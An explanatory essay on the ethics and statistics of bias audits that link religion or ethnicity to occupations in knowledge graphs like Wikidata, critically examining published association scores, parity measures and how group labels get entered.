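# Measuring associations between religion or ethnicity and occupation in knowledge graphs: the ethics of bias audits on public encyclopaedic data

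## What is a bias audit of a knowledge graph, and why is it ethically difficult?

A knowledge graph is a database of facts about people, places and things. A bias audit systematically measures whether the graph, or a model that learns from it, represents or treats some groups of people differently from others. Some auditors measure how strongly religions or ethnic groups are associated with particular occupations, so that they can find harmful bias before it spreads into search engines and other software. But to do this they have to sort people by religion or ethnicity, and they end up producing a table of groups and the jobs that supposedly go with them.

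### Triples, embeddings and guesses

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, which are statements in three parts. For an invented economist, Hanka Brusk, who is a Lutheran and a Sorb (the Sorbs are a small Slavic people in eastern Germany), the triples would be (Hanka Brusk, occupation, economist), (Hanka Brusk, religion, Lutheranism) and (Hanka Brusk, ethnic group, Sorbs). "Economist" and "Lutheranism" are also entries, and many other people link to them. In the graph, each entry is a dot and each triple is a labelled line between two dots. The format does not mark Hanka's religion as more sensitive than her job.

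In *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues distinguish open graphs, which anyone can read online, from graphs that companies keep for their own use. Wikidata is an open graph that the Wikimedia Foundation runs and volunteers edit. It has about 119 million entries and 24,000 volunteers a month, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025).

Even a graph of that size has gaps. Suppose nobody has entered Hanka's occupation. Link prediction means guessing a missing fact like this from the facts already in the graph. It usually uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to each entity and each relation. Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, used lists of 200 numbers. The program starts with random numbers and adjusts them so that each real triple in the graph scores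 higher than fake ones such as (Hanka Brusk, occupation, Lake Constance), which it makes by swapping in a random entity. After enough training, it can score triples that nobody entered. To guess Hanka's occupation, it scores her with every occupation and ranks the results.

Her university and birthplace affect that ranking, and her religion and ethnic group can too. If the economists in the graph are disproportionately Lutheran, then her being Lutheran may move "economist" up the list. An association score measures how much a group label raises or lowers the model's score for an occupation.

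### Where an association could do damage

The boxes of facts that Google shows with its search results draw on the company's own Knowledge Graph, which Google says it fills from hundreds of sources, Wikipedia among them. Programs that answer questions look facts up in such graphs too. In October 2025 Wikimedia Deutschland opened a database that lets language models consult Wikidata's statements before they answer. (That database also uses embeddings, but they serve to search text by meaning. They are not the link-prediction embeddings that the auditors test, so a finding about one does not automatically carry over to the other.)

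A skewed association can do harm when a program uses it to check new facts before they enter a graph. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, the embeddings associate politics with men, so the checker is less likely to accept a true statement that some woman is a politician. The mechanism is the same for religion. A correct entry for a Muslim economist could fail the check while a false one that fits the pattern gets through, and the next model trained on the graph would then learn from the error. The association can also last a long time. Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, a survey of social bias in knowledge graphs, point out that good embeddings take a lot of computing power to train, so developers tend to train them once and reuse them in many systems.

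All of this is hypothetical but plausible, and at least one real search panel has gone wrong in a similar way. In 2018 Google's panel on Emmanuel Macron, the French president and a former Rothschild banker, included the antisemitic nickname "candidate of Rothschild". Information Professionals Association's *The Google Feature Magnifying Disinformation* (2019) recounts that Google removed it after The Atlantic reported it. Link prediction may not have been involved, so the case is poor evidence about embeddings, but it is decent evidence that a slur can appear in a box that readers take for a reference work.

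### From words to graphs

The method began with word embeddings, which give each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, and the differences between lists also carry meaning. For example, the difference between "man" and "king" is roughly the same as the difference between "woman" and "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took a widely used embedding built from Google News articles and found that the same arithmetic produced the analogy in their title. They asked crowd workers to judge which analogies were stereotypes and which were harmless, such as sister and brother, and then tried to remove only the stereotypes. They were also worried about practical effects. In their hypothetical example, a search engine ranks two students'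 web pages that are identical except for the names, and it puts John's above Mary's because the embedding places computing terms nearer to male names.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that times how quickly people pair, for instance, white-sounding or black-sounding names with pleasant or unpleasant words. They replaced the reaction times with the closeness of word embeddings and reproduced the human results, both the innocent ones (flowers are pleasant, insects are not) and the racial ones. They could also predict the share of American workers who were women in 50 occupations, just from how close each occupation's name was to feminine words. Narayanan concluded in a Princeton CITP blog post, *Language necessarily contains human biases*,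 that some of these regularities are prejudices, some are facts about the world and some are trivial, and that algorithms have no good way of telling them apart.

*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) measured associations between ethnic groups and occupations. The researchers represented each group by a set of surnames and listed the ten occupations closest to it. The Hispanic list includes "housekeeper" and "janitor", and the Asian list includes "professor", "physicist" and "engineer". The White list includes "smith", at least partly because Smith is a common White surname, so the researchers dropped the word from their statistical tests. For Hispanic and Asian Americans, the scores tracked the groups' actual shares of each occupation in the US census, so the lists were not noise. They were also recognisably lists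 of stereotypes, and Garg and colleagues presented them as such.

In 2019, Fisher and colleagues, then at Amazon Alexa, extended the idea to knowledge graphs with a new measure based on nudging each person's embedding towards one group label and away from another. They described it as the first study of its kind, and it covered religion, ethnicity and nationality as well as gender. This moved the method from words, such as "Hispanic" or a surname, to records of individual people, many of them alive, with a religion or an ethnic group entered against their names.

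### Who is harmed, and how

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses the now-standard distinction between allocational and representational harms. An allocational harm is an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. If a recruiter's search tool ranks Hanka below equally good candidates because the model links Sorbs with farm work, she suffers an allocational harm. If a search panel presents farm work as the typical Sorbian occupation, the portrayal may be a representational harm even though nobody has lost a job over it. Blodgett and colleagues insist that such harms count in their own right, not only because they might lead to lost jobs.

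Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found the reasoning weak. About a third of the papers gave no apparent ethical reason for the work. Thirty named allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way of measuring it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite a hypothetical distant effect as justification, typically on the sorting of job applications, without measuring it. The reviewers asked researchers to state which behaviour of a system is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, even if the answer seems obvious.

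The criticism also applies to knowledge graphs. Kraft and Usbeck reviewed 18 papers on them and found that most lacked a clear working definition of social bias, and that only one drew on an established classification of harms. The 2019 audit does better than many, since its fact-checking example at least describes a mechanism, but it explains less about religion and ethnicity. For instance, Fisher and colleagues report that "economist" and "entrepreneur" lean towards Jews when compared with African Americans, and they call such results potentially harmful stereotypes without explaining the harm. Since being called an economist is not an insult, the harm presumably comes from the old libel that Jews control money, which the Rothschild nickname also draws on. Auditors need to state this so that readers can understand why the result might be harmful.

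### The difficulty

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model associates Sorbs with farm work. A stereotype is a claim about a category, so to test for it she needs the label "Sorb", a set of people who carry it, and a comparison group, which she has to choose. She then computes a score for each occupation. The result is a ranking of occupations by how "Sorbian" they are, which she has to report if she wants anyone to act on it. The ranking describes the model, but a careless reader will take it as a measurement of what Sorbs do for a living.

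An engineer who never measures associations between religion or ethnicity and occupation may be running a biased system without knowing it, and deleting the religion and ethnicity labels may not remove the bias. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026) describes how an attacker can deduce personal characteristics that the data do not explicitly contain. Refusing direct questions about these characteristics does not prevent this, because innocuous outputs, such as predictions of what a person might like, leak the same information. Kraft and Usbeck report a related failure, in which researchers trained a model to push its guesses about a person towards equal probabilities across a set of religions. Some of the bias survived, probably because other facts in the embedding carried the same information.

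That is a strong argument for somebody measuring. It is a much weaker argument for printing the full table, or for letting anyone who likes run the measurement on any group. A company could audit its own fact checker, repair it, and publish the size of the error without a league table of occupations. (Outsiders would then have to take the company's word for it, which has its own problems.)

Several objections are often confused here, but one can hold when the others fail. First, someone other than Hanka may have entered "Sorbs" against her name. If the label is wrong, or if she would reject it, she has a complaint before anyone computes a score. Second, even if every label is right, the score could reflect which Sorbs get into an encyclopaedia, or some quirk of the model, and we would learn almost nothing about Sorbs from it. Third, even if the score matches the world exactly, whether it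 wrongs Hanka to see her through a true statistic about her group is a moral question that better data cannot settle.

Whether publishing such tables strengthens readers' stereotypes, by contrast, is largely an empirical question. Hanka might also object to strangers compiling her religion along with that of thousands of other people, even if the results are never published, which is a complaint about the use of personal data. The purpose matters too, because the same score that helps an engineer fix a fact checker could help someone else guess a stranger's religion from her job.

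### Why religion and ethnicity are harder than gender

Most audits have examined gender. All the embedding audits in Kraft and Usbeck's survey did so, treating it as two categories, and only some also examined ethnicity, religion or nationality. This has changed little in newer work. Das and Soni (2025), in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, audited occupation predictions by gender and age for 21 countries and regions, and left religion and ethnicity for later. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) built datasets that record people's ethnicity and religion, among other attributes, but tested for bias by nationality and gender.

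Gender can be disputed, can change and is often assigned by other people, but each of these problems is worse for religion and ethnicity. Fisher and colleagues single out gender as an attribute for which a fixed label is potentially problematic, and they add that a person may have no value, one value or several for any of these attributes. There is no agreed list of ethnic groups. "Jewish" can name a religion, an ethnic group or both, so an auditor who files it under ethnicity takes a side in an old dispute. People convert, lapse or keep their faith private. An editor who has never met Hanka may decide that she is a Sorb from her surname or her parents' village, much as Garg and colleagues use surnames to represent ethnic groups. Wikidata's own guidance, however, asks for strong evidence before anyone adds an ethnic group.

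Labels for religion and ethnicity are also scarce. About 90% of the people in Wikidata have a recorded gender, according to figures that Kraft and Usbeck cite. In the copy of Wikidata that Fisher and colleagues used, 16,280 people had the ethnicity "African American" and 1,588 had "Jewish", compared with more than 87,000 male painters. There is little reason to think that the gaps are random. People tend to record what seems unusual to them, so a minority label may well be recorded where a majority one is not. An audit by religion or ethnicity therefore compares only the few people whom someone chose to label, while an audit by gender compares two very large groups that cover nearly everyone.

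Governments have used lists of people by religion and descent to find, expel and kill them. Women have also suffered legal and violent oppression as women, but their oppressors seldom needed a register to find them. For a religious or ethnic minority, the record itself can be dangerous, and an audit of bias by religion or ethnicity requires such records.

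## How do the audits measure association, and what have they found?

Comparing the scores that an embedding model gives two people from different groups for each occupation mostly reveals differences between those two people, not their groups. This is because a person's vector (the list of numbers that the model has learned for them) depends on everything the graph records about them. When Fisher and colleagues compared Barack and Michelle Obama to look for gender bias, "military commander" ranked among the twenty most female occupations, although the graph contained 1,077 male military commanders and no female ones. Comparing Donald and Melania Trump gave almost entirely different lists of occupations.

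Fisher and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of the group label, so they kept the person the same and changed the group slightly. Averaging over thousands of pairs would not have isolated it, because the military commanders in the graph are men, and a model that merely assigned people their correct jobs would score men higher for "military commander" on average.

### Nudging a person towards a group

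For Wikidata they used an embedding model called TransE, in which relations such as "occupation" have vectors too. To score a triple, the program adds the relation's vector to the person's vector and takes the dot product of the sum with the vector of the proposed answer. (A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when both vectors are long and point the same way.)

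Suppose an auditor wants to know which occupations the model associates with Sorbs rather than with Frisians, another small minority in Germany. The method has four steps:

1. She scores Hanka Brusk, the invented economist, for every occupation.
2. She takes the model's score for (Hanka, ethnic group, Sorbs), subtracts its score for (Hanka, ethnic group, Frisians), and moves Hanka's vector a small step in the direction that increases this difference fastest.
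3. She scores the altered Hanka for every occupation and records each change.
4. She does the same for everyone else in the graph, whatever their real ethnic group, averages the changes for each occupation, and ranks the occupations.

The averages are the association scores. A positive score for "farmer" means that making people more Sorbian and less Frisian, as the model represents these ethnicities, raised their scores as farmers on average.

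This looks like an experiment on a whole population, but with TransE, as Fisher and colleagues write its score, the result is exactly the same for every person. They count it as an advantage that the average can cover everyone and so does not depend on whom the auditor picks, but with this score that would be true without averaging.

To see why, write h for Hanka's vector, a for "Sorbs", b for "Frisians", p for "farmer", q for the relation "ethnic group" and r for the relation "occupation". The difference in step 2 is

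(h + q) · a − (h + q) · b = (h + q) · (a − b)

The direction that increases this fastest is a − b, whatever h happens to be. The altered vector is therefore h + α(a − b), where α is the size of the step (Fisher and colleagues used 0.01). The change in the score for "farmer" is

(h + α(a − b) + r) · p − (h + r) · p = α(a − b) · p

Hanka has dropped out, and so have both relations.

A toy example with vectors of two numbers shows the same thing. Let "Sorbs" be (2, 1), "Frisians" (0, 2), "farmer" (3, 1), "economist" (1, 4), and the relation "occupation" (1, 0). Then a − b is (2, −1), and the nudge adds (0.02, −0.01) to everybody. Put Hanka at (1, 1) and an invented Frisian footballer, Jelle Wiarda, at (−2, 3):

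| | Hanka, before and after | Jelle, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "farmer" | 7 → 7.05 | 0 → 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Score for "economist" | 6 → 5.98 | 11 → 10.98 | −0.02 |

Hanka and Jelle have very different scores, but the nudge changes them by the same amounts. It would do so for a million other people, and the average over all of them would still be +0.05 and −0.02. (ComplEx, the other model in the 2019 paper, has a more complicated formula, but that formula is also linear in the person's vector. Everyone gets the same change there too, although the relations stay in the result.)

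The association score compares labels with each other. For example, it measures whether the vector for "farmer" lies more in the direction of "Sorbs" or of "Frisians". This closely resembles the word-embedding tests, which Fisher and colleagues had rejected for knowledge graphs because directly comparing two entities ignores the relation between them, although their own score also ignores the relation in TransE.

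I think this changes the ethics in two respects.

The score does not show that anyone's treatment would change. In the example, the model still prefers "farmer" for Hanka and "economist" for Jelle after the nudge, so its first guesses are the same. Once the model is trained, an auditor can compute the whole ranking from the vectors for groups and occupations, without looking at any person's record. However, the training used people's religions and ethnic groups, and an auditor needs them again to count how many members of each group hold each job.

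### Publishers and restaurateurs

For ethnicity in Wikidata, Fisher and colleagues printed one comparison, between the labels "Jewish" and "African American". Five of the occupations that scored as "Jewish" are enough to show how the scores relate to the data. The percentages are base rates, worked out from the paper's counts:

| Occupation | Score | Jewish (of 1,588) | African American (of 16,280) |
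|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre director | 0.190 | 9 (0.57%) | 32 (0.20%) |
| Publisher | 0.122 | 16 (1.01%) | 18 (0.11%) |
| Economist | 0.104 | 27 (1.70%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Restaurateur | 0.089 | 1 (0.06%) | 21 (0.13%) |
| Linguist | 0.073 | 27 (1.70%) | 4 (0.02%) |

Fisher and colleagues considered "publisher" an extreme case. The graph had 18 African American publishers and 16 Jewish ones, yet the embedding associated publishing with Jewish ethnicity. The researchers could not identify the reason, and they took the result as a sign that their method finds biases that a count would miss.

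The raw counts of publishers look balanced because the African American group is ten times as large as the Jewish group. About 1.0% of the people labelled Jewish were publishers, compared with 0.11% of those labelled African American, so the occupation was about nine times as common in the Jewish group. The paper gives both group totals in a footnote to explain the similar counts, but it does not divide the counts by those totals, which would have revealed the bias.

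The score for "restaurateur" is puzzling because it associates the occupation with Jewish people, although the base rate is twice as high among African Americans. "Academic" scores as African American, at 0.098, although the occupation was slightly more common among Jewish people (6 of 1,588, or 0.38%) than among African Americans (51 of 16,280, or 0.31%). It is also odd that "theatre director" scores far higher than "linguist", since linguists were about 70 times as common in the Jewish group as in the African American group, and theatre directors only about three times.

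The restaurateur row is based on a single Jewish person. If the two groups had identical rates, we would expect about two Jewish restaurateurs, so finding one is not evidence of a difference. The embedding may have picked up something subtler than base rates, such as the places and institutions that restaurateurs share with other people in the graph, but one person is too few to tell. Fisher and colleagues left out occupations with fewer than 20 recorded people, which removes the worst noise, but they gave no margins of error. Their table lists "restaurateur" at 0.089, just below "economist" at 0.104, and readers can't tell from it that the counts support one score much better than the other.

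The skew towards "economist" is large, and the model has learned it, but more than 98% of the people labelled Jewish in that copy of Wikidata were not economists. Readers would struggle to guess that from a list headed "most Jewish professions".

For religion, the paper compares Catholicism with Islam, and most of the result is true by definition. Fourteen of the twenty most "Catholic" occupations are church offices or religious callings, and "imam" and "mufti" appear on the Islamic list. The Islamic list also includes "terrorist", which is a label that somebody had to apply. The remaining entries are harder to interpret. "Editor", with 117 Catholics and 18 Muslims, has a higher Catholic score than "archbishop", with 544 and 1, possibly because a dot product grows with the length of the vectors. An occupation with a long vector therefore gets a bigger score, whether that score is Catholic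 or Islamic. The paper does not give the total number of Catholics or Muslims, so readers cannot calculate the base rates.

### Two groups at a time

Every score in these tables is relative to one other group, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. Because the score is α(a − b) · p, "restaurateur" can come out as Jewish either because its vector points towards "Jewish" or because it points away from "African American", and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

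The choice of comparison group also introduces differences unrelated to ethnicity. African Americans are nearly all American, by definition, while the people whom Wikidata labels as Jewish come from many countries. "Translator" scores as Jewish, with 116 Jewish people against 5 African Americans, and "American football player" scores as African American, with more than 1,600 against 1. Some of these differences must be due to country rather than ethnicity. Comparing Jewish Americans with African Americans would have been fairer, but would have included even fewer people.

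Fisher and colleagues mention that an auditor can instead compare one group with the average of all the others. They point out that the result then depends heavily on which other groups she includes, and that groups with few members have noisy vectors. With either method, she has to choose what to compare the group with, and readers can't interpret the result unless she reports that choice.

### Measuring predictions instead of associations

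In *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs*, Keidar, Zhong and colleagues (2021) worried that auditors who decided in advance which characteristics to test, usually gender, could miss biases nobody had thought of. They wanted a program that would check many relations and flag the suspicious ones. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from their vectors, then measured how its predictions differed between groups.

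One of their measures is the demographic parity distance. For a single occupation, it is the difference between the share of a group whom the classifier assigns to that occupation and the share of everyone else:

|P(predicted politician, given Muslim) − P(predicted politician, given not Muslim)|

If the classifier predicts "politician" for 30 of 100 Muslims and 20 of 100 other people, the distance for that occupation is 0.10. The distances for all occupations add up to a total between 0, when the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, and 2, when the two groups have no predicted occupations in common.

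The predictive parity distance takes account of whether the predictions are right. It compares precision, meaning the share of the predicted politicians who really are politicians:

|P(politician, given predicted politician and Muslim) − P(politician, given predicted politician and not Muslim)|

If 15 of the 30 Muslims and 16 of the 20 others really are politicians, the precisions are 50% and 80%, and the distance is 0.30. The classifier's word is worth less when it is about a Muslim. (The text of the 2021 paper describes this measure as precision, but the formula printed there is for recall, the share of real politicians whom the classifier finds. It is therefore unclear which of the two the published scores measure.)

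These measures can conflict. In the paper's example, if every photographer in the graph were Christian, an accurate classifier would have a large demographic parity distance and a random one would have a small distance. This is a serious drawback for religion, because demographic parity would require the model to guess "imam" as often for Catholics as for Muslims. Predictive parity avoids that absurdity, but it treats the occupations recorded in the graph as the truth.

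Keidar and colleagues did not test religion or ethnicity, and the Christian photographers are only an illustration. On a sample of Freebase, an older open knowledge graph, they compared gender, language and nationality. Nationality had the largest demographic parity distances, from 0.28 to 0.36 depending on the embedding, while gender had the smallest, from 0.13 to 0.19. On a large sample of Wikidata, the program's top result was the position that someone plays in a sports team, with distances above 1.1. That is hardly a scandal, since goalkeepers tend to be footballers, and Keidar and colleagues say that a practitioner might leave it alone. (Kraft and Usbeck describe this result as gender bias, which is a misreading. The characteristic under test was the playing position itself.)

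The more worrying result was "given name", at 0.51 to 0.63, which Keidar and colleagues suggest treating as an unwanted bias because a name should not normally affect a person's job. This is the closest the study came to measuring an association with religion or ethnicity, since given names can reveal a lot about both. But names also reveal a lot about gender and age, and the study cannot show which of the four was responsible for the result.

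The classifier also distinguished only the five most common professions in the Freebase sample and the ten most common in the Wikidata sample, and put all the rest into a class called "OTHER". The audit therefore could not have detected a stereotype about a rarer occupation, such as restaurateur.

### A bad model can look fair

In *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction*, Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023) used the same kind of measure to compare two types of model. The first type, which includes TransE, learns embeddings only from triples. The second also uses a language model to read a short description of each person. All the tests were for gender.

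The embeddings' precision for men and women differed by less than half a percentage point, compared with 2 to 4 points for the models that read text. But their average precision across the occupations was only about 4%, compared with 45 to 51% for the text-reading models. When precision is that low for both men and women, there is very little room for a gap between them. A low bias score is therefore reassuring only if the model predicts occupations well, so auditors who publish bias scores should also publish the model's precision.

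The text-reading models had slightly better precision for men, but they found a larger share of the women who held each occupation (41 to 43%, against 31 to 32% of the men), even though 85% of the test data was about men. Women's scarcity in the data did not lead to consistently worse results for them, and there is no reason to assume that scarcity would do so for a religious minority.

### Do the scores agree with one another?

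Keidar and colleagues also computed Fisher and colleagues' association score on four types of embedding. For gender, the scores were 1.566 with TransE, 0.208 with DistMult, 0.047 with ComplEx and 0.010 with RotatE. Each type of embedding has its own scale, so these scores can't be compared directly. Even the ranking of the characteristics changed, with gender the most biased in TransE and DistMult and language the most biased in ComplEx and RotatE. Kraft and Usbeck conclude that auditors should use the score only to compare biases within one type of embedding.

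The rankings of occupations were just as fragile. In *Diversity matters*, Das, Guda and colleagues (2023) applied the score to gender in Wikidata data from 13 countries and regions, using both TransE and ComplEx. For the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, the two models' lists of the twenty most male occupations shared no entries, and neither did their lists of the twenty most female. Lists of 80 also overlapped little. For the United States, the male lists shared one or two occupations and the female lists seven or eight, while two random lists of 80 from the 1,886 American occupations would share three or four. Agreement looked much higher for Kenya, but Kenya had only 100 occupations, so any two lists of 80 would share at least 60.

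Das and colleagues also ranked occupations by the difference between the male and female base rates, and found that the top twenty ranked low in the embeddings. For American men under TransE, the disagreement was as large as the formula allows. This seems to contradict Fisher and colleagues, who reported a strong correlation between their scores and the counts. The results probably differ partly because a difference in base rates favours very common occupations, such as politician and footballer, while the association score does not. Das and colleagues also did not repeat the 2019 study exactly. Their version of TransE scores triples by distance, so the cancellation above does not apply to it. Still, if two standard models trained on the same facts produce such different rankings for gender, for which labels are plentiful, it would be rash to rely on one model's ranking for an ethnic group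 with 1,588 members.

The appendix to the 2019 paper repeats the Jewish and African American comparison on Freebase, which provides a partial check on the ethnicity findings. Five of the twenty most "Jewish" occupations in Wikidata reappear there: rabbi, economist, historian, political scientist and film score composer. "Publisher" and "restaurateur" do not, though some mismatch is inevitable because Freebase has a different set of occupations. The association with "economist" is therefore supported by both a large difference in base rates and a second graph, while the one with "restaurateur" is supported by neither. An audit that separated its findings in this way would show readers fewer stereotypes and give them better reasons to take the remaining ones seriously.

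Auditors have seldom done this. Kraft and Usbeck found that most papers treat a measure as valid if it detects patterns that match familiar stereotypes. This reasoning is circular. The auditor trusts the score because it links economists with "Jewish", then uses the score as evidence that the model has a stereotype about Jewish economists. "Restaurateur" matches no well-known stereotype, so it attracts no comment, although entries like it should make the auditor doubt the method.

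Only one of the studies in the survey compared its embedding scores with census data. It also used a more direct test, in which the researchers switched a person's recorded gender, retrained the entire model and looked at how its errors changed. This takes a lot of computation, but it shows what the model would do with the same person under a different label, which the nudge only seems to show. Kraft and Usbeck add that few papers explain how to tell a strong bias from a weak one, or a weak one from chance. They also warn that a system built on an embedding can be biased whether or not the embedding scores badly, so they prefer tests on the actual task.

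### Why so few audits cover religion and ethnicity

The 2019 figures describe an old copy of Wikidata and models from that period. Newer audits use better methods, but mostly on other characteristics.

Schwertmann and colleagues considered several characteristics besides gender but dropped them for lack of data. Their full collection held about 11 million facts about 1.5 million people, of which 27,805 gave a religion and 27,235 an ethnic group, about 0.25% each. Chekol, Radstok and Schäfer likewise report in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased* that over 97% of people in Wikidata have no known religion.

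The shortage of data gets worse at each stage of an audit. To measure predictions, the auditor needs people whose group she knows and whose occupation she has withheld from the model. In the sample that Schwertmann and colleagues used, 1,020 of the withheld occupations belonged to people with a known gender. Gender was recorded about 53 times as often as religion in that sample, so a similar test for religion would have had about 19 cases, spread across nine classes of occupation and all religions. Schwertmann and colleagues rejected even citizenship, which had 1,042 cases, because too few were in any one country other than the United States.

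In their link-prediction audit, Das and Soni avoided part of this problem by building a separate dataset for each country or region. For each occupation, they hid the job of half the people who held it, trained the embeddings on the remaining data, and used a classifier to predict whether each person had the job. With TransE, the classifier recognised 90% of the men and 86% of the women on average. With the newest of their four models, the figures were 90% and 81%. The method would work for religion in any country with enough people whose religion was labelled.

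Anyone who extends this audit to religion should be careful with its vocabulary. The audit calls an occupation "male-biased" mainly when the classifier recognises the men who hold it more reliably than the women, whereas Fisher and colleagues call an occupation male if its score rises when a person becomes "more male". If a classifier recognises all three female swimmers in a dataset but only half of several hundred male ones, swimming counts as female-biased in this audit, even though nearly all the swimmers are men. Das and Soni suggest that their categories may reflect which jobs women tend to do in richer and poorer countries, but that does not follow from differences in recognition. If the category were "Muslim" instead of "female", the same mistake would turn a measurement of a classifier's errors into a claim about what Muslims do for a living.

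*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* tested methods meant to make predictions fairer. Its Wikidata graph has 1.1 million people, connected by relationships such as parent and sibling, and the models predicted which of them were politicians. Improvements in accuracy tended to come with losses in fairness, more clearly than in the social networks and artificial datasets that researchers had used before. Since the graph also records religion and ethnicity, a model can use them to predict who is a politician, and fairness tests by gender and nationality would not show whether it does.

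## Who decides a person's religion or ethnicity in the data?

Anyone can add a religion or an ethnic group to Hanka Brusk's entry in Wikidata, and nobody has to tell her. The label may be self-stated, because she has publicly called herself a Sorb, or ascribed, because an editor inferred it from her surname. The triple is (Hanka Brusk, ethnic group, Sorbs) in both cases, so a model that learns only from triples cannot distinguish them. Fisher and colleagues do not describe checking who applied the label "Jewish" to the 1,588 people in their comparison, or on what evidence.

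### How a label gets into Wikidata

To add the label, an editor opens Hanka's entry and picks a property, Wikidata's word for a relation, such as "ethnic group" (P172) or "religion or worldview" (P140). The editor then picks a value, such as "Sorbs", and can attach a reference, such as an interview with Hanka. If the property requires a reference and the editor leaves it out, Wikidata saves the statement anyway and puts a small triangular flag beside it (Lindsey, Kuriger Suiter and Hanselman, 2022, *Ethical Considerations of Including Gender Information in Open Knowledge Platforms*). Another editor may later find a source, delete the statement, or do nothing.

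Often no human considers the individual person. Most edits to Wikidata come from bots, programs that edit automatically (Farda-Sarbas, Nest and Müller-Birn, 2019). Baker and Mahal (2024), in *I have always found the whole area a minefield*, describe how two bots assigned people a gender. An editor had deliberately left gender out of some new entries because she could not establish it. One bot added given names based on the people's first names, such as "given name: James". A second bot then added "male" because Wikidata classes James as a male name. Neither bot had any other information about the person. A bot that did the same with surnames could fill in thousands of ethnic groups in an afternoon, and the sourcing rule for ethnic groups is meant to prevent such guesses.

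### The rules for ethnic group and religion

The property page, Wikidata's *ethnic group (P172)*, warns editors that "a VERY high standard of proof is needed". In general, the person must have claimed the ethnicity, or scholars must widely agree on it, or the person must be fictional and portrayed that way. (The same page gives "race", "culture" and "tribal affiliation" as other names for the property, so it collects several things that many people would keep apart.)

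The first two conditions are alternatives, so scholars can in principle settle the ethnicity of a living person who has never mentioned it. Wikidata is stricter about sexual orientation, as Baker and Mahal point out. It accepts only the person's own unambiguous statement while they are alive, and considers historians' views only after their death. State laws in Saxony and Brandenburg, where most Sorbs live, define a Sorb as anyone who professes to be one, and forbid anyone to dispute or verify it. Under these laws, a scholarly consensus that Hanka is a Sorb would carry no weight, though it would be enough for Wikidata.

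Wikidata's property for religion, P140, is much looser. A dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, contains Wikidata triples that use P140 for Muhammad Ali (Islam) and Steven Spielberg (Judaism), but also for a mosque and for the Jewish people as a whole. The meaning is clear enough for a mosque, but for a person "religion" could mean belief, membership, practice or upbringing, and the triple does not record which.

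Wikidata's general guidance for properties that may violate a living person's privacy, quoted by Lindsey and colleagues, is that editors should leave such statements out unless they are widespread public knowledge or the person has openly supplied them. For religion, that would be a weaker test than self-identification, because a guess becomes public knowledge if enough newspapers repeat it. An older version of Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons was stricter about article category tags. Editors could tag a living person with a religion only if the person publicly identified with it and it was relevant to their public life.

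Enforcement is inconsistent even where the rule is strict. When Baker and Mahal counted, fewer than 110,000 entries had an ethnic group, and roughly half of those lacked the required source. Bots regularly delete the unsourced values, but new ones keep appearing. An auditor who downloads Wikidata the day before a deletion run may therefore get a noticeably different set of people labelled as Sorbs from one who downloads it the day after.

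Whether a label has a source does not determine whether it is right. Hanka may well have said that she is a Sorb in an interview that nobody cited. According to a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, developers planned a first version of Wikidata's "citation needed" check that would test only whether a reference existed. A note that a bot had imported the statement from Wikipedia would pass. About half of the ethnicity labels fail even this test, and some of those that pass would presumably fail the written rule.

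Other databases copy both the property and its wording. The MaRDI portal, a German database for mathematical research, has an *ethnic group (P622)* property that repeats Wikidata's warning word for word.

### Citizenship in place of ethnicity

Because editors record ethnicity so rarely, readers and programs use citizenship instead. Baker and Mahal illustrate the problem with Stuart Hall (1932–2014), a cultural theorist who spent much of his career studying how people come by racial and ethnic identities. Hall's entry in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography* mentions that he had African, Scottish and Portuguese ancestry and by far the darkest skin in his family. He left Jamaica at nineteen, never thought of himself as English, and did not think of himself as simply Jamaican either.

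Wikidata lists Hall as a citizen of the United Kingdom and of Jamaica. Neither statement is false, although Jamaica was a British colony when he was born and when he left. A program that looks for Hall's ethnicity will find these two countries but nothing about his descent, so a user will probably guess his ethnicity from the countries. Hall objected to this use of citizenship as a rough substitute for a fixed ethnic identity.

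The property began in 2013 as "Nationality". An editor soon renamed it "country of citizenship" to make it unambiguous. A month later another editor noticed that Dante could not have been a citizen of Italy, which was not yet a state. The editor still wanted to use the property for historical figures because "it sounds sort of obvious to most people that Dante is Italian". Editors worked around this by creating entries for historical countries, such as the Republic of Florence, but they never settled the general question. Baker and Mahal conclude that many citizenship statements still record something closer to nationality. Their evidence, one biography and several years of editors' arguments, shows how the confusion arises but not how common it is.

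Citizenship is a poor substitute for missing ethnicity labels, although data on it is plentiful. It reflects a mixture of passports, birthplaces and editors' assumptions. It is also useless for identifying minorities within a country, since an auditor would count both Hanka and the Frisian footballer Jelle Wiarda as German.

Baker and Mahal do not think Wikidata should add an ethnicity to Hall's entry. Their own database, Beyond Notability, covers women in archaeology, history and heritage in Britain. They left ethnicity out of it because they doubt that a triple can express something so dependent on time and place. They concede that the omission risks hiding Black British people from the historical record, and that readers may assume everyone in the database was white.

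### Labels that a language model supplied

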